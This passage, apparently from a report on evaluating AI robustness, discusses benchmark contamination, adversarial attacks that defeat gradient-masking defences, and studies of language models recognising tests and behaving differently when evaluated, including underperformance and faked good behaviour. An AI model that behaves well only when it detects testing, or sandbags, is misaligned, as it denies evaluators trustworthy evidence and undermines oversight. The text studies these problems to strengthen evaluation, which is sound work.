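Freiesleben quotes the psychologist Denny Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if differences in the property cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for abilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess them internally. Borsboom's standard is easier to apply to the dose reader, because evaluators can change one feature of the notes at a time and see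 whether the system's answers change as they should.

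## Failure modes that AI robustness tests share

Evaluators learn little from changing one feature of the notes at a time if the system has trained on notes like these, or behaves well only because it recognises a test. At least four causes can make several robustness tests give false passes at once: contamination, attacks too weak to find a flaw, the system's recognition of tests, and assumptions shared by all testers about how the system will be used. Each cause affects a different set of tests, so evaluators need to know which causes their current tests have not ruled out before they choose another test.

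### Contamination by reworded questions

Test questions can get into training data by several routes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts and teaching materials that discuss a benchmark's questions, copies of the benchmark's files, and practice questions in the same style. The standard precaution is to search the training data for passages that match the test word for word. That search misses reworded questions, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that these still inflate scores.

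Many robustness tests are reworded versions of a known benchmark, which take little work to make because evaluators can keep the original answers. But if a system trained on the original questions, or on someone else's rewordings, the new test is very close to its training data.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for what they call semantic duplicates in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. These are training items that would teach a model to solve a test question, however different the wording. They searched 1 per cent of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76 per cent of the questions from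 CodeForces, which are harder. None of the standard filters they tried, including those that several AI companies have described, removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to at least 86 per cent on that half, and by just as much on the other half. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions made almost no difference. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed at about 28 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned to answer MuSR's kind of question rather than to reason in general, but this is weak evidence because guessing would give about 24 per cent. The effect also varied by task. Reworded logic puzzles barely helped, while reworded programming tasks improved results on a second programming benchmark too.

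In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated from Olmo 3, about 4 examples in 10,000 for each question. Three models scored roughly 10 to 11 points higher on the half of the questions they had not practised than they did after training without duplicates. The contamination was still heavy overall, because duplicates of 125 questions together made up 5 per cent of the data.

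The gain on unpractised questions means that an evaluator can get inflated scores even after holding back half of a benchmark or writing new questions to the same pattern. If the dose reader's developer had trained it on thousands of notes in the style of test A, the reader might do well on any new note in that style but no better than before on a real one.

Contamination also distorts a common measure of robustness, which is how far a score falls when evaluators reword the questions. If a system has memorised only the original wording, the fall makes it look more fragile than it is. If it has also trained on rewordings, both scores are too high and the fall may disappear, making the system look robust.

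Contamination can inflate scores by a large amount. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53 per cent on those benchmarks, compared with 42 per cent for one trained on 15,000 clean examples. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) is more reassuring. It compares 47 models on original and reworded questions, and most of them gained by similar amounts and kept their places in the ranking. However, a correct ranking would not show whether any dose reader stays within its limit.

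A test needs both new material and an unfamiliar format to avoid contamination. *FictionalQA* (2025) mentions two common precautions, constantly updating benchmarks and keeping test sets on a private server. These keep the questions from leaking but do not stop developers from practising on the format. Test B does better because it uses real notes from new hospitals, which were not written to fit a benchmark's format. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, the developer has probably trained towards that test.

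### Defences that hid their gradients

Tests that use fresh material can still all wrongly pass the same system if they search for flaws in the same way. The best-documented case comes from attacks on image classifiers.

An attacker with full access to a classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In projected gradient descent, which was the most popular attack for testing defences, the attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping the total change too small for a person to notice. A quicker attack takes a single step. The two differ in strength, but both fail against gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless although small changes may still fool the classifier.

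Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Each of the six, when used alone, left the classifier with at most 9 per cent accuracy on the attacked images.

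The defences masked the gradient in three ways, each of which had a remedy.

- Some cleaned the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image alone, which was nearly true.
- Some altered the image at random, so that a gradient from one run was misleading. Averaging over many random alterations gave a useful one.
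- Some repeated a calculation so many times that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Describing the image by different variables avoided the repeated calculation.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking, which are results that should not occur if the attacks work properly. An attack with full access should do at least as well as one without, many small steps should beat one step, and allowing a larger change should not make an attack less successful. With no limit on the change, an attack should always succeed, and random guessing should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. An evaluator who explains a departure from these expectations, as Wimsatt's fourth step requires, may find the masking. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, complain that researchers came to treat a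 clean result on this checklist as proof that a defence does not mask gradients, although some defences that do so do not fit the checklist.

Masking can also happen by accident. Let *z*ᵢ be the classifier's score for label *i*, *p*ᵢ the probability it gives that label, and *y* the correct label. The gradient of the usual measure of error is

(*p*ᵧ − 1)∇*z*ᵧ + Σ *p*ᵢ∇*z*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, *p*ᵧ is nearly 1 and every other *p*ᵢ is nearly 0. Both terms then nearly vanish, and the computer may round them to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this with a published defence. Dividing all the scores by the same constant leaves every decision unchanged, so it cannot make the classifier any less robust, yet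 it made a failing attack work.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks in a package called AutoAttack. Three use the classifier's gradients in different ways. The fourth, Square Attack, only tries changes to the input and looks at the outputs, so masking the gradients cannot stop it. They ran the package on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points. In Schupbach's terms, Square Attack can rule out the explanation that a classifier survived because its gradients were useless, which another gradient attack often can't do.

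### Testing by attack today

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences, in September 2026. Croce and Hein had proposed it only as a minimum test, and masking has kept turning up. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers so confident that their gradients were rounded to zero. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work that found masking under some settings in TRADES, a well-established training method. The same mistake has spread to privacy tests. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that some defences against reconstructing training data looked good because evaluators kept using fixed attacks.

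Reporting only an average can hide the worst cases, even when the attack is strong. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) chose a few training images that a small change could probably push from one label to another. They gave these images wrong labels, trained a defended classifier on them, and tested how easily a small change would bring back the right label. With one established defence, an ordinary attack succeeded on 37 per cent of images, while 91 per cent of the mislabelled images reverted to the right label. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a classifier that has learned the other images correctly already tends towards the right label. Jung and Szyller are still correct that 90 per cent accuracy under attack does not show how small a change would fool the classifier on the other 10 per cent.

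*Position* (2025) argues that robustness problems are less clearly defined for language models than they were for image models, and harder to solve and evaluate. Outside researchers eventually broke more than 50 published defences for image models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) expects them to break fewer defences for language models, because the attacks cost more and fewer people can afford to run them. If so, the fact that nobody has broken a language model defence is weaker evidence that it works than it was for image models.

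Test C has a similar weakness. Clinicians trying to mislead the dose reader will probably use tricks they know, such as putting a discontinued dose next to the current one, and a second group would try much the same ones. A program that rewrote a note thousands of times, keeping the dose the same and checking the system's answers, would search differently. So would attackers who knew how the developer had protected the system. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack is enough to defeat a defense, so a defender has to show that none exists. For some systems, a mathematical proof can do this by showing that no change below a certain size alters the answer to a given input. The proof removes the worry that the attacks tried were too weak, but only for the kind of change it covers.

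### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. A simple program for extracting doses could hardly do this, but a dose reader that runs on a general-purpose language model might.

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025 by showing nine leading models 1,000 records of interactions and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The usual score for this task, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The best models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which an AI agent uses software tools. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the exercise with newer tests and twelve models. Those models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model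 in each company's family scored highest.

Some of this result could reflect the choice of records. About 76 per cent of the tests were chats, compared with 56 per cent of the real interactions, and the rest of both groups involved agents. But a model that labelled every chat a test would score only about 0.60, so this difference cannot explain most of the result. Li and colleagues regard their figures as upper limits on what models detect, because they asked the models directly, and a model that isn't asked might never assess whether it is in a test.

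A system can falsely pass a test even if it recognises tests unreliably. Suppose the dose reader classifies 80 per cent of test notes and 20 per cent of real ones as tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80. It makes 0.5 errors per 100 doses on notes it classifies as tests and 6 on the rest. In tests it averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6 errors per 100, which is within the limit of 2. In hospitals it averages 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.9. Larger test samples would only confirm the figure of 1.6. Testing with typing errors, new hospitals and misleading notes would not help either if the system responds to being tested and not to what the notes contain.

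It is less clear whether current systems behave this way than whether they could. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests language models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. However, the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. In tentative experiments that peralice describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took improper shortcuts much less often when its instructions mentioned a test, while its predecessor's behaviour hardly changed. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that telling models they were being evaluated made them distort information less and take fewer risky actions, but also made them slightly more likely to underperform.

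In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its score, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it. Test recognition can therefore cause false failures as well as false passes, so an evaluator cannot assume which way a score is wrong.

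Evaluators also cannot rely on systems to mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When researchers asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for version 4.5, but it mentioned a test without prompting in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo Research saw early versions of Opus 4.6 recognise tests so often that it doubted its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

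Contamination can add to the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites evidence that models, even if they never mention a test, may act more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training. A developer could remove every test question from the training data and still leave hundreds of articles about how evaluators work in it.

### What testers take for granted about use

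Testers can also agree because they all left out the same condition. Nobody can fully measure this, since a complete list of omissions would include conditions no tester has thought of. Comparing many tests makes some omissions easy to see. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that most security tests use a fixed attack, although real attackers adapt. It also observes that well-known benchmarks test agents one at a time, even though an attack can spread between agents. Published results also tend to omit how often a defence blocks legitimate work. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks but also blocks 40 per cent of ordinary requests would be little use.

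Much research on image classifiers assumes that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Athalye and colleagues note that training against such changes gives only limited protection when the size of a change is measured differently. A classifier could therefore withstand all four attacks in AutoAttack and still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it.

All three of the dose reader's tests supply a complete note. Suppose nurses on busy wards paste in only the last paragraph, and the system fills in the customary dose when the real one is missing. It could pass tests A, B and C and still fail on those wards every day. A fourth test from another organisation would probably share the assumption that notes are complete, much as opponents and supporters of group selection built the same simplifications into their models. Watching nurses at work or running a short trial on a few wards would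 be more likely to expose that assumption.

### Dung and Mai's table

A table can help keep track of shared failure modes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made one for seven techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Many developers hope to make AI safe by combining several imperfect techniques. As with tests, this adds little if the techniques all fail under the same conditions.

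Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people (RLHF), from another AI system (RLAIF) or from a supervisor less capable than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve. Representation engineering alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

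Dung and Mai judged whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
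| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Checking a task is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely | All except Scientist AI | – |

The three feedback techniques require few resources and fit current practice, but they fail under almost the same conditions. Using all three would therefore add much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, and the last condition is the only one that clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses.

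The judgements are tentative, and the text does not always match the table. For instance, the text suggests, contrary to the table, that faked good behaviour and collusion could defeat amplification. An entry means only that a technique might fail under a condition, not how likely it is to fail. Two techniques in the same row could fail on different occasions.

### The same table for tests

Dung and Mai left safety tests out of their analysis, but the method also works for such tests. The rows become tests and the columns become causes of false passes. In each cell, the evaluator asks whether that cause could let a system that isn't robust pass that test. The answers for the dose reader might be as follows.

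| Evidence | Contamination | Weak attacks | Test recognition | Assumptions about use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, public benchmark with typing errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test B, notes from new hospitals | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Test C, misleading notes by clinicians | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack by people who know the system's defences | Unlikely | Partly | Yes | Yes |
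| Examination of the system's internals | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Checks on doses in real use | No | Partly | Partly | No, on the wards checked |

Tests A and B get a "yes" for weak attacks because they contain no deliberate attacks. The claim covers writers who want the system to fail, so passing these tests leaves that part of the claim untested.

The columns are more useful than the rows. A single "unlikely" in the contamination column makes memorisation a much weaker explanation for passing all the tests, because a system that passes test A by memorisation will probably fail test B. In the test recognition column, the first four rows are all "yes", so passing a fifth or sixth test of the same kind would not make recognition a less likely explanation. Recognition could then limit the evidence however many tests a system passed, as the common flaw did in the earlier calculation.

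The table can also justify adding a test that looks poor by itself. Suppose 30 per cent of non-robust systems pass test A, and evaluators can add one of two tests. The first passes the same 30 per cent, so 30 per cent still pass both. The second is cruder and passes 50 per cent of non-robust systems, but its errors are independent of test A's, so only 15 per cent pass both.

A "yes" in this table, as in Dung and Mai's, doesn't give a probability, and evaluators can fill in only the columns they have thought of. If the same panel of model judges marked several tests, the table would need a column for shared judges.

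### Looking inside the system and watching it in use

Varying the inputs does not stop a system from recognizing tests, so evaluators have looked for evidence that does not depend on how the system behaves in a test, such as its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity inside six models. In every model, the classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that a model's internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, whether or not the model mentions it, but does not show that the model uses that information.

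Evaluators can also change the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed models' internal signal that they were being tested, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. If the dose reader made 1.6 errors per 100 doses on test B, and 5 after evaluators suppressed the signal, the evaluators would have good reason to distrust the original pass. If the error rate stayed the same, the system might be sound, or the evaluators might have suppressed the wrong thing. This method requires access to the system's internals, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.

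Developers have begun to publish such evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates and does not always put this recognition into words. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), internal evidence for the later Mythos 5.2 linked recognition to a definite choice by the model in 43 per cent of the records from one set of audits, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Correcting a test score would require that estimate.

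Errors in real use are more direct evidence. In the example where the dose reader made 1.6 errors per 100 doses in tests and 4.9 in hospitals, pharmacists who checked 1,000 ordinary doses would find about 49 errors. It would not matter if the system sometimes mistook real notes for tests, since those mistakes are part of how it behaves in use. But the pharmacists would have to choose the doses at random, after the system had read them. If they checked only notes that went through a special queue, the system might treat that queue as another test.

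Evidence from real use also has gaps. The first months may include no deliberate attacks or unusual layouts, and patients bear the risk while evidence is being gathered. Before release, evaluators can only imitate real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that such imitations came much closer to real traffic than traditional tests did, on several measures of how far OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised a test. But evaluators still choose what goes into an imitation, so it could omit the half-pasted notes from the busy wards, as tests A, B and C did.

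## What to conclude when robustness tests disagree

When a system passes some tests and fails others, evaluators face a different problem from the shared failure modes that matter when it passes every test. Suppose the dose reader reads 1,000 doses in each test, with a limit of 20 errors. It makes 10 errors on test A (typing errors), 14 on test B (new hospitals) and 70 on test C (misleading notes), so it passes A and B and fails C.

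### Possible explanations

Bad luck cannot explain the failure, because a system that met the limit would practically never make 70 errors in 1,000. There are three other ways to read the results:

- The tests measure different properties. Test C might mostly measure whether the system can follow a patient's medication history, while the others measure whether it can read a badly typed or unfamiliar note.
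- One of the tests is faulty. The notes in test C might be so confusing that the reference doses are wrong, or tests A and B might have given false passes.
- The system is robust over only part of the range.

Wimsatt's third and fourth steps, determining how far a result extends and explaining why it breaks down, are meant for cases where tests disagree. He reasons that one thing cannot have two different values, so when two instruments disagree, either they are measuring different things or the difference comes from how an instrument interacts with its object. He calls a mismatch "an almost magical opportunity for discovery", because researchers can learn from it about both the object and the instruments. Two sound tests of a robustness claim can also disagree because they cover different parts of the claimed range.

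A faulty answer key is the easiest of these explanations to check. Two pharmacists could read notes from test C without seeing the reference doses or the system's answers. Those notes should include some that the system apparently read correctly, because if the pharmacists review only its apparent errors, correcting the key can raise the system's score but not lower it.

Such faults are common enough to take seriously. In τ-bench, a benchmark where AI agents handle customer-service requests, researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that agents' accuracy was significantly higher when the faulty tasks were removed. Agents also seemed better at judging their own chances of success, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. The agents' robustness scores did not reliably improve.

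### Deimos

A mismatch between a result and what is already known can expose a flaw in an instrument. Image processing removed the moon Deimos from pictures of Mars. Scientists already knew about Deimos, so they could conclude that averaging the images removed anything that moved.

Wimsatt describes several ways to recover Deimos. A lower threshold for what counts as a signal would include it, probably as a smear and along with some noise. A different sampling rate could capture it in effectively the same place more than once. The program could also search for something that moves around Mars as Deimos does.

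The overall score on test B can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose 80 of its 1,000 doses come from notes that list a discontinued dose next to the current one. The system misreads 6 of these 80 doses and 8 of the other 920. Its error rate is 7.5 per 100 on the first group and 0.9 on the second, but its overall rate is 1.4, so the system passes. Many notes in test C also list both doses, so the failure there gives evaluators a reason to look for this group in test B.

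Wimsatt adds that how much researchers can learn from a mismatch depends on how much they already know. The scientists could blame the program because they were sure about the moon. Evaluators are seldom that sure about an AI system, so they have to check the test separately.

### Artificial and natural changes to images

Researchers who tested image classifiers disagreed about whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. All the classifiers sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The artificial changes included noise, blur, simulated fog and deliberate attacks. For the natural changes, the researchers used unmodified images from other sources, such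 as ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test, which can make unrelated kinds of robustness look connected. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness,

*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁),

where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and *β*(acc₁) is the accuracy on changed images that one would expect from a standard classifier with the same acc₁. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models.

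Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Classifiers trained to resist attacks showed effective robustness to small differences between neighbouring video frames, averaging 6.7 percentage points on one dataset. But this training lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that comparable classifiers without it usually did better on the same frames.

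Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that results on artificial tests are a poor guide to how models handle natural changes. They built four new datasets, including one of 30,000 artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects and one of shopfront photographs from Google Street View. They trained the shopfront classifiers on pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a newer camera. Each test changed the camera, the year or the country and kept the other two the same.

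The table gives error rates in per cent. The last three methods add distorted or restyled copies of the images to the training data.

| Training method | Ordinary shopfronts | Older camera | France | Artworks and renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2 | 28.6 | 56.7 | 63.9 |
| Style Transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

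Testing on photos from an older camera hardly changed the error rate, but testing on photos of French shops roughly doubled it. DeepAugment improved results on artworks but made them slightly worse on French shops. None of the methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried helped consistently across all their datasets.

They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs and found that every method that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with real blur. This is consistent with the low correlation on ImageNetV2, because Taori and colleagues had averaged many corruptions together and accepted that particular ones might predict particular natural changes. They also found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on the artworks. A model's accuracy on artificial blur is probably a good guide to its accuracy on real blur, but a poor guide to how well it handles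 French architecture.

Biases in how ImageNetV2 was built may explain part of the drop in accuracy on it. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for those biases would reduce the drop to 3.6 points.

### Language models and agents

In newer systems too, robustness depends on the type of change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026. It tested them by making software tools fail at random, changing data formats and rewording instructions. Most agents kept nearly all their ordinary accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but they differed widely in how well they handled rewording. The good results might partly reflect mild tests, since the researchers say their changes represent only some of those that agents meet in practice.

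For multiple-choice questions, *LANTERN* (2026) reports that typos caused moderate drops in accuracy, while replacing the correct option with "None of these" caused large ones. The second change arguably tests a different ability, because the model must reject every specific answer instead of recognising the right one. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that the effect of a change depends strongly on which part of the prompt it alters.

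Model size is also more strongly associated with robustness to some changes than to others. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models by inserting faults into their step-by-step reasoning. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 0.194 rise in the robustness score for arithmetic errors, but only a 0.006 rise for unnecessary extra steps, which even small models handled well. Together with the weak correlations among safety benchmarks, these results make it unsafe to assume that a system robust to one kind of change will be robust to another.

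The design of an evaluation can also produce disagreement. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge. If evaluators changed all of these between two tests, they would find it hard to say why the results differed.

### Stegenga's objection

Robustness analysis relies on agreement, so it may be of little use if disagreement is this common. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that evidence of several kinds is "usually discordant", and that robustness gives no guidance in the cases where scientists need it most. In *Rerum Concordia Discors* (2012), Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent evidence, where one method supports a hypothesis and another opposes it, from incongruous evidence, where the methods' results differ so much in kind that comparing them requires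 further, possibly doubtful, assumptions.

Stegenga's example is a dispute about how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to believe it spread by contact, because outbreaks did not spread over long distances and staff seldom caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded plane. Stegenga knew of no agreed rule for combining such evidence. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies to this criticism with lessons from clinical research.

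Incongruity is a smaller problem for the dose reader, because all three tests count errors per 100 doses. Probability theory also supplies a rule for combining the results, but it needs numbers that evaluators may not have. With the earlier pass rates of 90 per cent for robust systems and 30 per cent for others, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a failure has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7. If the tests are conditionally independent, two passes and a failure give

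3 × 3 × 1/7 ≈ 1.3,

which would raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.56. It seems odd that a system could fail so badly and still gain support. The calculation treats the failure as an ordinary one, although 70 errors are far over the limit. If a robust system would fail this badly 1 per cent of the time and a non-robust one 30 per cent of the time, the ratio for the failure is 1/30 and the probability falls to 0.23.

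Stegenga is right that the rule does not resolve the disagreement by itself. The answer depends on how often a robust system would do this badly on test C. Evaluators can estimate that only by finding out what went wrong, which is a good reason to examine the failure before combining results.

### Averaging the scores

The dose reader's average over the three tests is 3.1 errors per 100 doses, above the limit of 2. But if evaluators added four more tests like test A, with 10 errors each, the average would fall to 1.9 and the unchanged system would pass.

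An average is more useful when its weights match real use. Suppose 2 per cent of a hospital's notes resemble those in test C and the rest resemble those in test B. The hospital should expect 0.98 × 1.4 + 0.02 × 7 ≈ 1.5 errors per 100 doses, which would help it plan for its pharmacists' corrections. Averaging also makes sense for repeated measurements of the same thing. If a second team wrote 1,000 similar misleading notes and the system made 60 errors, the average, 65 per 1,000, would be a better estimate than either result alone.

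Even a well-weighted average is misleading if someone can choose the conditions, since an attacker could send far more misleading notes than the hospital expected. An average also hides rare but serious harm. An agent that behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and caused a catastrophe the rest would still have an excellent average. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score.

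### Letting the worst result decide

If test C is sound, the original claim is false, because the claim covers writers who want the system to fail. The worst result is also the right one to use when an attacker can choose the conditions or a single failure would be intolerable.

This rule becomes too harsh when evaluators test many small samples. Suppose a system makes 1.5 errors per 100 doses at every hospital, and evaluators check 200 doses at each of 20 hospitals. The chance that at least one hospital's sample exceeds the limit is about 98 per cent. Evaluators should retest the worst hospital with a larger sample before they reject the claim. They should also check the test itself, since under this rule one bad answer key could make every system fail.

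### Narrowing the claim

Suppose the pharmacists confirm the reference doses in test C, and the evaluators then find that 64 of the 70 errors come from the 500 notes that list a discontinued dose next to the current one. The other 500 notes account for 6 errors, or 1.2 per 100.

Excluding writers who want the system to fail would be a mistake, because test B contains honest notes with the same feature and the system misreads those too. Staff also cannot tell what a writer intended. Excluding notes that list more than one dose of the same drug would be better, if the hospital can reliably spot them and send them to a pharmacist. The evaluators can check the explanation by deleting the discontinued doses from the 500 notes and running the system again. If the errors mostly disappear, those doses were probably the cause.

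Narrowing the claim is right when evaluators can explain the failure, and when users can recognise the excluded cases and handle them another way. The narrower claim must also cover enough cases to be useful. If the excluded notes were 8 per cent of the total, as in test B, the system might still save a lot of work, but if they were half, the narrower claim could be true and still be of little use to the hospital.

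The narrower claim needs a new test because evaluators chose its boundary after seeing the results. Suppose a system averages 3 errors per 100 doses in every layout, and evaluators try 100 doses in each of ten layouts. It will stay within the limit in about four of them by luck alone. If the evaluators then restrict the claim to those layouts, they will find about 1.4 errors per 100 doses in the existing results, but about 3 in new notes with the same layouts.

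*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a similar result from attempts to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. The researchers selected a version of each corrected classifier based on accuracy on one set of data, and this accuracy significantly overestimated performance on separate test data. They warn that if a group has only two examples in the first set, a long search may select a version that gets both right by chance.

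For the dose reader, the evaluators should write down the narrower claim and then collect new notes, some with one dose per drug and some with two. They should expect no more than 2 errors per 100 on the notes with one dose and many more on the notes with two. If the system does badly on both kinds, the narrower claim is false as well. If it does well on both, the second dose probably did not cause the failures in test C, and the evaluators still have to find out what did.

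## Several tests compared with one strong test

Evaluators with money for new tests can spend it all on one demanding test or divide it among several ordinary ones. A single test that very few non-robust systems pass can be better evidence of robustness than three dissimilar ordinary tests.

Suppose a strong test passes 90 per cent of robust dose readers and 2 per cent of non-robust ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. Passing three independent weaker tests, each with pass rates of 90 per cent for robust systems and 30 per cent for non-robust ones, has a ratio of (0.9 / 0.3)³ = 27. The table shows the results for 1,000 systems, half of them robust, under three rules for accepting a system.

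| Rule | Robust systems accepted | Non-robust systems accepted | Chance that an accepted system is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the strong test | 450 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Pass all three ordinary tests | 365 | 14 | 0.96 |
| Pass at least two of the three | 486 | 108 | 0.82 |

Requiring a system to pass all three tests is worse than using the strong test, because it accepts more non-robust systems and rejects 27 per cent of the robust ones (1 − 0.9³) instead of 10 per cent. Allowing one failure accepts nearly all the robust systems, but also more than a hundred non-robust ones.

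Ordinary methods can give a single test a low false-pass rate. A larger sample may be enough if the main danger is that a system passes by luck. If systems might fail only under difficult conditions, evaluators can fill the test with notes that combine typing errors, unfamiliar layouts and discontinued doses.

### Doubt about the strong test

The case for the strong test depends on its false-pass rate of 2 per cent, which is hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, evaluators would have to see the test fail 149 non-robust systems in a row. If one of 50 such systems passed, the observed rate would be 2 per cent, but a test with a true rate of 8 per cent would do at least that well about one time in twelve. At a true rate of 8 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be only about 11.

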